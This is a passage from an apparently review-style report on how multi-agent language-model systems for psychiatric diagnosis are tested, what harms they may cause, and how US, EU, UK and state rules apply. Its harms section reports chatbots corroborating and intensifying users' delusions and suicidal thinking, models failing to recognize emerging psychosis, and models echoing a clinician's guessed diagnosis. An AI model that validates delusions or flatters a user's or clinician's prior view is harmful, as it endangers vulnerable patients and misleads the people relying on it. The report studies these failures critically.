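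Burdisso and colleagues also found that the interviewer's prompts reveal the participant's label. The person who controls Ellie, the animated interviewer, chooses from a fixed set of 191 prompts. The researchers trained the same program twice, once on only the participants' words and once on only Ellie's. The version trained on Ellie's words did slightly better, with an average F1 of 0.88 compared with 0.85.

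The follow-up questions explain this result. Ellie may ask many people whether they have ever been diagnosed with depression, but asks "how long ago were you diagnosed" only if they say yes. The program learned to detect a few such questions. A second program scored 0.84 on the later half of Ellie's side of the interview, where most of these questions come, and only 0.60 on the first half.

A follow-up, *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026), repeated the experiment on other collections, including ANDROIDS, a set of Italian interviews in which clinicians had diagnosed the depressed participants. It used both a keyword-based network and Longformer, a language model that reads words in context.

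| Interviews | Program | F1, participant's words | F1, interviewer's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ, development | Keyword network | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development | Longformer | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test | Keyword network | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test | Longformer | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| ANDROIDS | Keyword network | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| ANDROIDS | Longformer | 0.79 | 0.98 |

The shortcut is strongest in the Italian interviews, even though the interviewers were told to say as little as possible. It is much less useful on the DAIC-WOZ test group, where Longformer does better with the participants' words. The keyword network's scores fell by about 0.26 between the development and test groups, whether it used the interviewer's words or the participant's. Part of that drop probably comes from choosing the best settings on the same 35 interviews that produced the published score.

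These programs learned the shortcut from labeled examples. The agents that Ye and colleagues tested on DAIC-WOZ had no such examples, but a language model hardly needs them to infer what "how long ago were you diagnosed" implies. Ye and colleagues therefore removed the interviewer's words, which helps only partly because participants also say that they still see a therapist. A clinician would be right to consider such remarks, but they make the interviews a poor test of whether a system can recognize depression in someone like Mara, whom nobody has diagnosed. The missing medical records in *MoodAngels* were a similar clue.

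Some of the labels are wrong. Watawana and colleagues corrected the yes-or-no labels of several people in E-DAIC, an extended version of the collection, because they contradicted those people's questionnaire scores. Chen and Peng also used an extended version to test their checking agent, and its benefit was about two people in 56. A couple of wrong labels in the test group could create or erase a difference of that size.

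### Judging a system by its own transcript

Many studies use a language model to grade the interviews, since experts are slow and expensive. The model can reliably detect whether an interviewer was polite or repeated itself. It is much worse at detecting what is missing, and Xu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between its ratings of an interview and the accuracy of the diagnosis. A model that rates simulated patients higher than real ones may also give higher ratings to interviews that suit simulated patients.

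Human experts have the same difficulty when they see only the transcript, as the two psychologists did in Mohammadi and colleagues' study of volunteers. This can also distort comparisons between systems. PsyCIDRA and the plain system were each scored against reference diagnoses based on that system's own interviews. An interviewer that uncovers a confusing history gives its diagnoser a harder job than one that stops at a simple story, so the better interviewer could end up with the lower score. Comparing two diagnosers on the same transcripts avoids this problem, but it can't reveal what both interviews missed.

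Other studies take the reference diagnosis from outside the conversation. Mohammadi and colleagues report that the developers of TalkToAlba, an interviewing system for nine disorders, asked 303 participants which diagnoses clinicians had given them in the past. This method keeps the reference independent of the system's questions, but it relies on participants' memories and counts anyone with an undiagnosed disorder as healthy. A separate interview by a clinician who hasn't seen the system's transcript would be better than either method and would show which important facts the system missed.

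### New languages, cultures and clinics

Most of these studies each covered only one language and a narrow group of people. The DAIC-WOZ participants were military veterans and members of the public from greater Los Angeles. Xu and colleagues' real cases came from a single Shanghai hospital. Of about 4,500 outpatients, they kept only the 1,709 with good records and transcripts. Two-thirds were women and fewer than 1% were under 18. PsyCIDRA conducted its interviews in Persian with volunteers in Iran.

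None of the multi-agent studies described so far tested one system on comparable patients in two languages or two countries, so how well any of these systems would transfer is largely unknown. They may well transfer poorly, since PsyCIDRA's accuracy fell from 83.0% to 60.5% when it was tested on a wider range of disorders, even though the language, simulator and underlying model stayed the same.

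Shortcuts probably transfer worst of all. The keyword network relied on questions about therapy and coping in the English interviews, but on questions about family, work and the past week in the Italian ones. A program that had learned the English shortcut would gain little from it on the Italian interviews, and nobody could tell this from its excellent score on the English ones.

Clinicians' habits also differ between places. In the DSM-5 field trials, about a quarter of patients at both the Mayo Clinic and the San Antonio center had bipolar I disorder, but kappa for that diagnosis was 0.73 at Mayo and 0.27 in San Antonio. A system moved from Mayo to San Antonio would almost certainly seem to get worse, even if it handled the new patients just as well. Having the same outside clinicians assess patients at both places would show whether the system or the reference diagnoses had changed.

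## What harm can an unvalidated diagnostic tool do?

A tool that scores well on simulated patients or unreliable labels can still harm real people. Serious harm has already occurred among users of general-purpose chatbots. The documented cases don't involve multi-agent diagnostic systems, but researchers have tested those systems mainly on records and simulated patients, so few real patients have been exposed to the risk.

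Experiments show that clinicians often accept wrong advice from AI, that some models respond badly to people in crisis, and that changing a patient's stated race can change the diagnosis. Most of the risks of using several agents are plausible but have not been measured.

### Harm that has already happened

Many of the documented cases involve delusions. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, from using chatbots. It also cites lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o intensified delusions and suicidal thinking, and press reports of similar conversations that preceded hospitalization, suicide or violence. A case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describes a person in a state similar to Mara's during the ten days on steroids, but more severe.

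These cases don't show how common such harm is or how much the chatbot contributed, since a substance that causes mania can do so without a chatbot. The case report also cites an OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. That figure counts users who may be ill, whether or not ChatGPT made them ill. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found only seven articles on "AI psychosis", and six of them were conceptual.

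### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a clinic uses a tool to screen 1,000 people for a disorder that 5% of them have. The tool's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, which is better than most results in psychiatric research.

| | Has the disorder | Doesn't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool raises an alarm | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Tool clears the person | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

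Only 45 of the 140 people the tool flags have the disorder, a precision of 32%, even though it correctly classifies 900 of the 1,000 people. In a specialist clinic where 40% of patients have the disorder, the same tool would have a precision of 86%. A developer who tested it only in that clinic could honestly report the 86% and still mislead a family doctor.

A stricter cutoff would reduce the 95 false alarms but miss more than five people. Language models may also raise more false alarms than this example assumes. *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a UCSF study in which models identified many correct diagnoses from clinical descriptions but added too many others. The models added fewer when given decision trees written by experts.

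### What each error can lead to

The five people whom the tool wrongly clears may stop looking for help, and their doctors may stop asking questions. If one of them is suicidal, the delay could be fatal. A tool can also identify depression correctly but miss suicide risk. In Bi and colleagues' test, GPT-4o missed most of the people at risk of suicide when given a plain prompt.

For Mara, the more likely danger is a wrong prescription. If a tool reports major depression, her doctor may prescribe an antidepressant. In some people with bipolar disorder, an antidepressant taken without a mood stabilizer can trigger mania, although the risk varies with the drug and the patient. One safeguard is to stop the software from recommending treatment until it has the necessary history. *AI as a Task-Replacing Tool for Psychiatric Care* (Correll, 2026) describes a system that would follow this rule by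 asking about past mania before it offers any options. Correll is chief medical officer of the company developing it.

The opposite error could also harm her. If a tool mistook a reaction to steroids for bipolar I, she might take lithium for years, with regular blood tests and some risk to her kidneys and thyroid.

If a clinician checks each of the 95 false alarms properly, most will lead only to an unnecessary appointment. If nobody does, the label can stay in the record and affect later care for unrelated illnesses. *Diagnostic inequalities relating to physical healthcare among people with mental health conditions* describes an experiment in which nurses read about a patient with a possible heart attack. On average, they put the probability of a heart attack at 50.6% for a patient with no mental illness, 49.5% for one with anxiety and 35% for one with psychosis. Anxiety barely changed their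 estimate, but a false label of psychosis could delay treatment for a heart attack.

In a similar experiment with physicians, 59.4% correctly diagnosed a vitamin-deficiency anemia when the patient did not have depression, compared with 40.7% when the patient did. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15).

### Do clinicians catch wrong advice?

Having a clinician make the final decision, which developers often cite in response to these worries, protects patients only if the clinician notices when the tool is wrong.

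*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to psychiatric diagnosis. The researchers gave 21 clinicians and trainees the records of four real children each, two with help from software and two without. The software highlighted behavior that matched the DSM-5 criteria for autism and suggested a diagnosis. The researchers deliberately included cases in which the suggestion was wrong.

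Participants were right in 57.1% of cases with the software and 66.7% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the software was wrong, trainees were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right in 66.7% of cases. Judging by the reported percentages, these results come from only four decisions by trainees and six by trained clinicians. Participants' confidence was high whether or not the software was right, which is worrying because a confident clinician has less reason to ask a colleague.

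Wrong suggestions from a diagnostic tool can greatly reduce clinicians' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters deliberately made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On scans with a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A tool that usually works would also build trust through runs of correct suggestions.

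Written evidence can make wrong advice more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built an agent that searches medical texts, checks whether it has found enough and answers with citations. Forty-six dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing the agent's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

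The physicians also judged whether each citation supported the agent's answer. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the agent was wrong. When no citation seemed to support the agent, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%). When at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23 (35%). The citations may not have changed their minds, since a physician already convinced by the answer might have read its citations more generously. But the result is a good reason to doubt that adding DSM passages to a diagnosis will make errors easier to spot.

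The harm from wrong AI advice seems to depend on users' experience and on when they see the advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a study of nearly 800 people who used an AI tool to assess skin conditions. For laypeople, the model's explanations improved accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady despite bad advice, but they deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own. A clinic could reduce this risk by asking clinicians to record a diagnosis before the software shows one.

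Findings on how much clinicians rely on AI advice differ between settings. In a small, mostly nursing sample, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The same paper cites a study in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice.

A randomized trial in real clinics is also somewhat reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot called PreA assisted some patients' consultations. The researchers trained a program to tell those patients' medical notes from the notes of patients who hadn't used PreA, and it did no better than chance. Doctors were evidently not copying PreA's assessments wholesale. However, the comparison pools all patients, so it can't show what doctors did in the few cases in which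 PreA was wrong.

Nearly all of these experiments test wrong suggestions, but clinicians may find it harder to notice a question that was never asked. Correll proposes that patients complete an interview with an animated character at home, so that clinicians can skip screening questions in areas such as trauma or substance use where the patient reported no problem. This would save time, but if a clinic did the same for mania and Mara had answered "no" at home, her psychiatrist might never ask about that summer.

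### Suicidal thoughts and emerging psychosis

People in immediate danger will sometimes use a diagnostic tool, and the average quality of a model's replies is a poor guide to how it handles them. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026), in *Between Help and Harm*, sent about 2,000 messages from mental health datasets to five models, three times each. Another model graded the replies using a protocol from clinical experts. It rated between 0.26% (GPT-5-nano) and 2.79% (Grok-4-fast) of all replies as harmful, but 17.5% of Grok-4-fast's replies to messages about self-harm. On a five-point scale, the grader was within one point of the human experts 84% of the time, while the experts were within one point of each other 95% of the time, so the smallest percentages are uncertain.

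The same model can also be less safe inside another company's product. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent 30 questions about suicide to five models in March 2026, 100 times through the public website and 100 times through the application programming interface (API), which developers use to build their own products. Clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each question.

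The models directly answered the riskiest questions 4.6% of the time on the websites and 24.8% of the time through the API. The websites probably add filters that the API lacks. This matters for multi-agent systems because developers usually connect their agents through an API. The researchers gave the models no safety instructions, so a carefully built product would probably answer such questions directly less often, but its developers would have to build and test the protections themselves.

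Models can respond less safely as conversations get longer. Moore and colleagues replayed parts of their 18 users' conversations to newer models and had another model grade the replies. When the user expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after the researchers added 350 earlier messages. They had selected conversations that went badly, so these rates would be too high for ordinary users. But the increase suggests that a safety test of a few messages may not predict how a model behaves late in a long interview.

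Models can also recognize psychosis too late or not at all. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from an invented user who slowly develops psychotic beliefs. Four raters judged each reply. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, never treated the beliefs as a possible clinical problem. Six others did so only from day 21 onward. Two versions of GPT-5.1 recognized the problem on days 7 and 14 but never advised the user to step back from the chatbot.

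Three Claude 4.5 models recognized it within six days. The researchers thought Haiku 4.5 reacted too soon, because it recommended disengaging on day 3, when the user had described only mild experiences. Each model had only one conversation, and the script did not adapt to its replies, so the exact days mean little.

A diagnostic agent instructed to look for psychosis might well do better than these general chatbots. But a multi-agent system may give those instructions to one agent while a different agent talks to the patient. Even PsyCIDRA, which has a dedicated safety tool, was flagged for poor crisis handling.

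### The same symptoms, a different diagnosis

In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a patient's background changes the diagnosis a language model gives. They wrote 1,152 case descriptions in matched sets that kept the symptoms identical but varied the patient's stated race, sex, age, income, English ability and place of residence. Half described clear anorexia nervosa, and the rest could also suggest depression or another disorder. Ten older models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4, each gave a single diagnosis for every case.

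In the clear cases, the models almost always diagnosed anorexia, whatever the patient's background. The ambiguous cases were very different.

| Patient described as | Anorexia | Major depression |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| Black | 15.6% | 62% |
| Latine | 7.4% | 71% |
| Male | 29.8% | 49.1% |
| Female | 17.5% | 37.4% |

The paper describes Black patients as "over 6 times more likely" than White patients to be diagnosed with depression. The 6 is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when the outcome is common. The share of Black patients diagnosed with depression was 2.5 times the share of White patients, which is still a very large difference for identical symptoms. Asian patients received an anorexia diagnosis in 46.4% of ambiguous cases, more than any other group. Age had little effect.

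An ambiguous case has no agreed correct answer, so these figures show unequal treatment but not which group the models misdiagnosed more often. Requiring the models to give one diagnosis may also have magnified small biases. But real cases are often ambiguous, and clinicians are most likely to want a second opinion on those.

Other studies have found that race and language affect treatment recommendations more than diagnosis. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025) summarizes a test of four models in which diagnoses stayed mostly the same across races, but treatment recommendations often changed when the patient was African American. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, ChatGPT-4o gave the same description an average depression rating of 68.2 in English and 66.7 in Chinese. Its rating of how likely it was to recommend a therapist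 fell further, from 81.2 in English to 72.3 in Chinese. A developer who checked only whether diagnoses matched across groups would miss these differences in treatment recommendations.

### What several agents may add

One agent's early mistake can spread to the others. Suppose an agent that summarizes Mara's interview writes "no history of mania" when nobody asked. An agent that reads only the summary cannot tell whether Mara denied past mania or was never asked about it, and a judge agent may then cite the summary as evidence. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that errors can become embedded in a chain of agents in this way, but it discusses business processes and does not measure the effect. Researchers could measure it in psychiatry by inserting one false statement into the first agent's output and counting how many final diagnoses change.

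Clinicians may also treat agreement between agents as independent confirmation. In the screening example, suppose a clinic acts only when two agents both raise an alarm. If their errors are independent, both will flag 50 × 0.9² = 40.5 people with the disorder and 950 × 0.1² = 9.5 people without it, on average. Precision rises from 32% to 81%. If the agents always make the same mistakes, they flag the same 140 people and precision stays at 32%. A clinician who sees two matching alarms can't tell from them whether the agents' errors are independent.

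Researchers have measured shared errors, though not in a working multi-agent system. All ten models in McCalla and colleagues' study diagnosed depression more often in Black patients than in White patients. The models agreed most about Latine patients, the group with the highest rate of depression diagnoses. A vote among these models would have preserved the bias and might have made it look like consensus.

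Using different backbone models may not help much. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), an audit of simulated patients, found that demographic details accounted for 70.3 percentage points of the variation in average responses, while the choice of model accounted for 1.5. But the models applied those details differently, so mixing models might cancel some biases and leave others. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues averaged three models' grades of crisis replies and found that the average matched human experts no better than the best single model did.

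*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that a model may repeat a clinician's suggested diagnosis as if it had reached it independently. If Mara's doctor writes "probable depression" on the referral, every agent that reads it could lean toward that diagnosis. The doctor would then receive several reports that appear to confirm the original guess but only repeat it.

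A debate or an audit also produces more written reasoning than a bare diagnosis does. Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that well-supported text can persuade physicians to abandon correct answers, but the agent they studied worked alone and answered questions about skin disease. Nobody appears to have tested whether a multi-agent transcript persuades psychiatrists more than a single model's explanation does. A transcript might even help psychiatrists if it shows where agents disagreed or conceded.

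Using several agents may also put private information in more places. Mara's transcript could include her employer, her illness, her spending and what her sister said about her. If three agents run on three companies' models, each company receives some or all of the transcript and may keep a log. Systems that look up past cases also need a store of other patients' records. Running every agent on the hospital's own computers would avoid sharing the data with outside companies, but the hospital would still have more copies to protect.

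The psychiatric studies discussed here don't measure whether extra agents lead to more leaks. Moore and colleagues' experience shows that removing names automatically is not enough. After they used software to replace identifying details, eight researchers found details it had missed. The team judged that they could not reliably remove such details from the longer conversations, and did not release the data. A full psychiatric interview could present the same problem.

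### When the alternative is no diagnosis

Refusing to use an imperfect tool can also do harm. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues cite figures showing that nearly half of the world's people live in countries with fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 inhabitants. In sub-Saharan Africa, there is fewer than one per 500,000. For many people there, the realistic alternative to a tool that misses 5 of 50 cases is a health service that misses most cases.

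More than a third of UK adults in an October 2025 survey, cited in the case report on manic psychosis, had already used a chatbot for mental health support. Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health*, warn that patients may mistake the output for professional advice. A specialized tool with tested crisis procedures could be safer than the chatbots people use now, even if it is worse than a psychiatrist.

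This is a strong argument for developing such tools, but it doesn't show that any particular one helps. Validation is scarce even among commercial products. Correll's interview cites a 2025 review that found 84 AI decision-support products for mental health care. Only seven had regulatory clearance in the United States, the UK or Europe, and those seven had five peer-reviewed validation studies between them. Chatbot research has a similar gap. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) cites a review of 160 studies, of which only a small minority tested whether the chatbot worked.

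Where psychiatrists are scarce, a tool can also flag more people than they can assess. If one psychiatrist serves 100,000 people and the tool from the screening example screens all of them, it would flag 14,000. Assessing them at 90 minutes each would take 21,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work, and two-thirds of that time would be spent on people without the disorder. Unless other health workers can assess and treat people, most of those with the disorder would still go without care, and urgent patients might wait longer.

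Counting how many people use the tool therefore can't show that it improves access. A better test would randomly assign some clinics or districts to use it and others to continue as usual. Researchers would compare how many people with a disorder receive a correct diagnosis and suitable treatment within a few months, and how long the most urgent patients wait. They should include people who never use the tool because they lack a phone or don't speak its language, and report results separately for the groups that models tend to treat differently. Clinicians should also interview a random sample of the people the tool clears, because the results would otherwise omit the cases it missed.

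## What must be shown before clinical use, and what do the rules require?

As of December 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not appear to have authorized any generative AI system, single-agent or multi-agent, to diagnose a mental disorder. But developers can sell software that suggests diagnoses to a clinician without FDA review if it meets four conditions, so a tool can legally reach the US market before anyone has shown that it works.

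### What regulators have authorized

By November 2025, the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of which used generative AI for a mental health condition, according to its *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The background paper for that meeting, *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), reports fewer than twenty authorized digital mental health devices of any kind. Many of these treat conditions such as insomnia or depression.

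Some devices assist with diagnosis. Attention tests measure traits such as impulsivity to help clinicians assess ADHD, but they don't determine whether someone has it. Autism diagnosis aids give the clinician a statistical estimate of whether a child may have autism.

The FDA authorized one of these autism aids, Cognoa's Canvas Dx, in 2021 for children aged 18 months to 5 years. Its machine-learning program combines questionnaires from a parent and a clinician with ratings of home videos, and returns "positive", "negative" or no result. In a study of 425 children, specialists confirmed autism in 81% of those with a positive result and ruled it out in 98% of those with a negative one. But the program gave a result for only about a third of the children. It assesses only autism and doesn't hold a conversation, so the evidence for it does not apply to a language model that interviews adults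 and chooses among many disorders.

Other products for patients have begun to use language models. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes UpDoc, a diabetes app that the FDA cleared in December 2025. A language model talks with the patient, but a fixed algorithm calculates insulin doses under a plan the patient's doctor set.

The closest mental health products are in a pilot program. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* lets selected manufacturers offer devices it has not authorized in clinician-supervised outpatient care while they collect data, and expects them to apply for authorization later. MedTech Dive reports that the behavioral health companies Limbic and SonderMind have joined. Limbic's product, Unpacked, provides talking therapy by phone, and SonderMind's app supports adults who are already receiving therapy or medication. Both products treat people rather than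 diagnose them. Unpacked also excludes people with suicidal thoughts or psychotic disorders, according to Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026). A diagnostic interviewer could not exclude such patients as easily, because these problems may be unknown until the interview.

### How intended use changes a tool's status

The FDA regulates software according to its intended use, which it judges from the maker's claims, the product's design and how the maker distributes it. A disclaimer such as "this is not a diagnosis" may therefore not be enough to avoid regulation. The same language model could fall into different regulatory groups depending on its intended use.

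| What the software does after Mara's interview | Likely status in the United States |
|---|---|
| Drafts a note of what she said for her psychiatrist to correct | Usually not a medical device |
| Gives her psychiatrist a ranked list of possible disorders, with the evidence for each | Not a medical device if it meets four conditions |
| Tells Mara that she has major depression | A medical device, which would normally need authorization |

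A small change can move a product from one group to another. If the note-taking software adds "probable major depressive disorder" to its draft, it is making a diagnostic suggestion. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association warned the FDA's advisers that note-taking tools may develop in this direction.

The four conditions come from a 2016 law, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. The current version, dated January 29, replaced one issued three weeks earlier. To stay outside the device rules, software must:

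- not analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing
- work from medical information, such as symptoms, records and guidelines
- support a health professional's judgment without replacing it
- let the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently

A multi-agent system that reads a psychiatrist's notes and returns a differential diagnosis could meet all four. One of the FDA's examples is close to this case. It describes software that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to give a clinician a differential diagnosis, or a single diagnosis if the alternatives are highly improbable. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software. A single diagnosis of major depression for Mara would be hard to justify under this example, because bipolar disorder is not highly improbable if nobody has asked about mania.

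Some of the systems described earlier would probably count as devices. The FDA treats an image as medical if software analyzes it for a medical purpose, whatever the reason for taking it, so the video system from UTHealth Houston and Yale is probably one of them. Software for urgent decisions also counts as a device, because the clinician has too little time to check its reasoning. This probably includes software that warns that a patient is about to attempt suicide.

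The last condition is the hardest for a multi-agent system to meet. The FDA recommends that the maker describe the algorithm, its data and its test results in plain language, and that the output identify missing information. A transcript of the agents' debate does neither. Mara's psychiatrist would need to know how often the system is right about similar patients, and that the system has no information about any past mania. The FDA also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, including by failing to act when the software gives no prompt.

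If a product does qualify, it may reach clinics without the FDA checking its accuracy, so a hospital would have to ask the maker for evidence and assess that evidence itself.

Separate rules cover products that only promote a healthy lifestyle. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* explains that such software is not a device if it is low-risk and unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) updated this policy on January 6, 2026. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) lists relaxation and stress management among the permitted claims. Under this policy, an app could offer Mara breathing exercises for stress, but it could not tell her that her sleeplessness points to bipolar disorder.

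### What the FDA's advisers asked for

In November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about a hypothetical product, a prescription chatbot that treats adults whom a clinician has already diagnosed with depression. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes several possible extensions, including one that would diagnose and treat depression without a prescription or a clinician and another that would do the same for several conditions related to sadness.

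The committee considered these versions much riskier. Its members thought AI systems could not yet reliably rule out other conditions, judge severity or detect suicide risk. Before a system diagnoses people by itself, they wanted close agreement with clinicians, validated ways to rule out other disorders, extensive randomized trials, and a way for the system to stop or call for human help when it is uncertain. The committee only advises the FDA, and models have improved since. But its concern remains reasonable, because the interviewer that Schmidgall and colleagues trained in 2026 still missed a critical topic in most of its interviews.

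Committee members rated the version for several conditions as the riskiest. This creates a problem for developers. A tool that covers only depression is easier to test, but it can't diagnose depression properly without considering bipolar disorder. Each device authorized so far targets a specific condition, which may encourage narrow tools. The committee's demand for validated rule-outs suggests a compromise. A depression tool would not have to diagnose bipolar I, but its maker would have to show that it recognizes people like Mara and refers them to a clinician.

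In August 2026, the FDA asked for public comments on how to regulate generative AI devices. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, sets no requirements. It proposes judging risk by how much the software does on its own and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA doesn't propose a separate framework for agents that plan and carry out several steps, but asks whether they need extra checks.

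The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The regulatory specialist Adrienne Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency has been reluctant to make this trade in practice. The trade would be especially risky for diagnosis, because missed cases may go unnoticed or unreported.

### Europe, the UK and US state laws

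The EU exempts less software than the United States. Its Medical Device Regulation puts software that provides information for diagnostic decisions in Class IIa or higher, even if only clinicians see the output. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death, for example if a tool misses suicide risk. An independent organization (a notified body) must assess products in these classes before they are sold. The ranked list for Mara's psychiatrist could therefore not need FDA review but still need outside assessment in Europe.

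The EU's AI Act adds requirements for such devices, including good data, record-keeping and human oversight. The law as passed in 2024 set these requirements to start on August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as August 2, 2028. The duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI starts earlier, on August 2, 2026.

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency also bases its decisions on a product's intended purpose. In 2025 it published guidance on which digital mental health products count as medical devices. The regulations date from 2002 and leave much software in the lowest class, in which manufacturers declare their own compliance. The agency plans to move more of it into higher classes. Limbic Access, a chatbot that collects information from people who refer themselves to National Health Service talking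 therapies, gained Class IIa certification in 2023. It supports, but does not replace, a clinician's assessment.

US states can add their own restrictions, and Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025) lists Illinois among the states that have taken up the issue. A 2025 Illinois law bars licensed therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. The law covers diagnosis as well as treatment, so a psychologist there probably could not leave Mara's assessment to an interviewing agent. Its definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so it is less clear how the law applies to psychiatrists.

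Nevada bars companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide professional mental health care, and largely limits clinicians to using AI for administrative work. Utah permits mental health chatbots, but companies must disclose that the chatbots are AI and face restrictions on what they may do with users' data. A system that conducts interviews could therefore be legal in one state and illegal in another, however accurate it is.

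### Tools that prepare the psychiatrist's interview

Some developers avoid the hardest legal questions by leaving the diagnosis to a clinician. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Psychiatry Department Leads on Setting High AI Standards* (2026) describes PhippsBot, a text chat that would collect a patient's history and write a report for the psychiatrist to read before the first interview. These interviews can take several hours, which limits how many new patients the department can see. PhippsBot would ask follow-up questions when a patient seems to have misunderstood or contradicts an earlier answer. Jacob Taylor, a psychiatrist working on the tool, emphasizes that it does not give advice or make decisions.

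PhippsBot was still in development in September 2026, and the announcement includes no test results. Supervision reduces the danger of a wrong diagnosis, but PhippsBot's report could still discourage a psychiatrist from asking again about past mania, as Correll's at-home interviews could. A test should therefore check both whether the report is accurate and what psychiatrists ask after reading it.

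Clinicians may adopt a tool widely before anyone has measured its effects. Clinicians at Johns Hopkins have used AI transcription for more than a year and report that it saves time. Researchers there only recently received $150,000 to study how it affects the way clinicians document mental health symptoms.

Other tools are closer to diagnosis, including the decision-support system mentioned earlier. Its developer says in *AI and the Future of Psychiatry* (Correll, 2026) that his company is "cleared to sell it". He doesn't name a regulator, so this does not establish that the FDA has authorized the system.

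### Silent tests on consecutive patients

A tool may meet the legal requirements without being shown to help patients. To find out whether it does, developers can start with tests that pose little risk to patients and continue only if the results are good. The FDA's discussion paper lists similar methods, and the agency's advisers favored a gradual approach that begins under a clinician's supervision.

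In a silent test, the system assesses real patients but nobody treating them sees the result. The test should include every consecutive patient who agrees to take part, even those with incomplete records or an unclear diagnosis. Sun and colleagues excluded such records, but a clinic could not. The developer should choose the models, instructions and cutoffs before the test and keep them unchanged, because adjusting them during the test would make the results look better than they are.

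This method is well suited to agents that read finished transcripts. Researchers could run a single model, a majority vote and the full multi-agent system on the same transcripts to learn, at little extra cost, whether the additional agents help with real patients.

An interviewing agent can't run silently, as Innolitics points out, because each question affects what the patient says next. The patient would instead need a separate session with the agent while a clinician watches. The psychiatrist would still not see the agent's diagnosis, but the observing clinician would have to act on any sign of immediate danger.

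STARD-AI, a 2025 reporting guideline for studies of AI diagnostic accuracy, covers how researchers chose the patients, what reference standard they used and how they handled the data. TRIPOD-LLM is a similar guideline for research on language models. Reports on multi-agent systems should also give each agent's model version and instructions, the information it received, and the rule for ending a debate, because other researchers need these details to test the same system.

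### Independent structured interviews

The silent test needs a reference diagnosis that doesn't depend on the system's questions. A trained interviewer who has not seen the transcript should give each patient a SCID or a similar structured interview. Unclear cases also need the longer LEAD assessment described earlier. Independent interviews are feasible for at least some products. Kintsugi, a company that screens for depression and anxiety by analyzing people's voices, told the FDA's committee that it had compared its results with structured interviews in blinded trials.

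Interviewing only the people whom a tool flags can overstate its sensitivity, because the cases it misses are not counted. In the earlier example, a tool flags 140 of 1,000 people, including 45 of the 50 with the disorder, so its sensitivity is 90%. If researchers interview only the 140, they find 45 people with the disorder, all flagged, and calculate a sensitivity of 100%.

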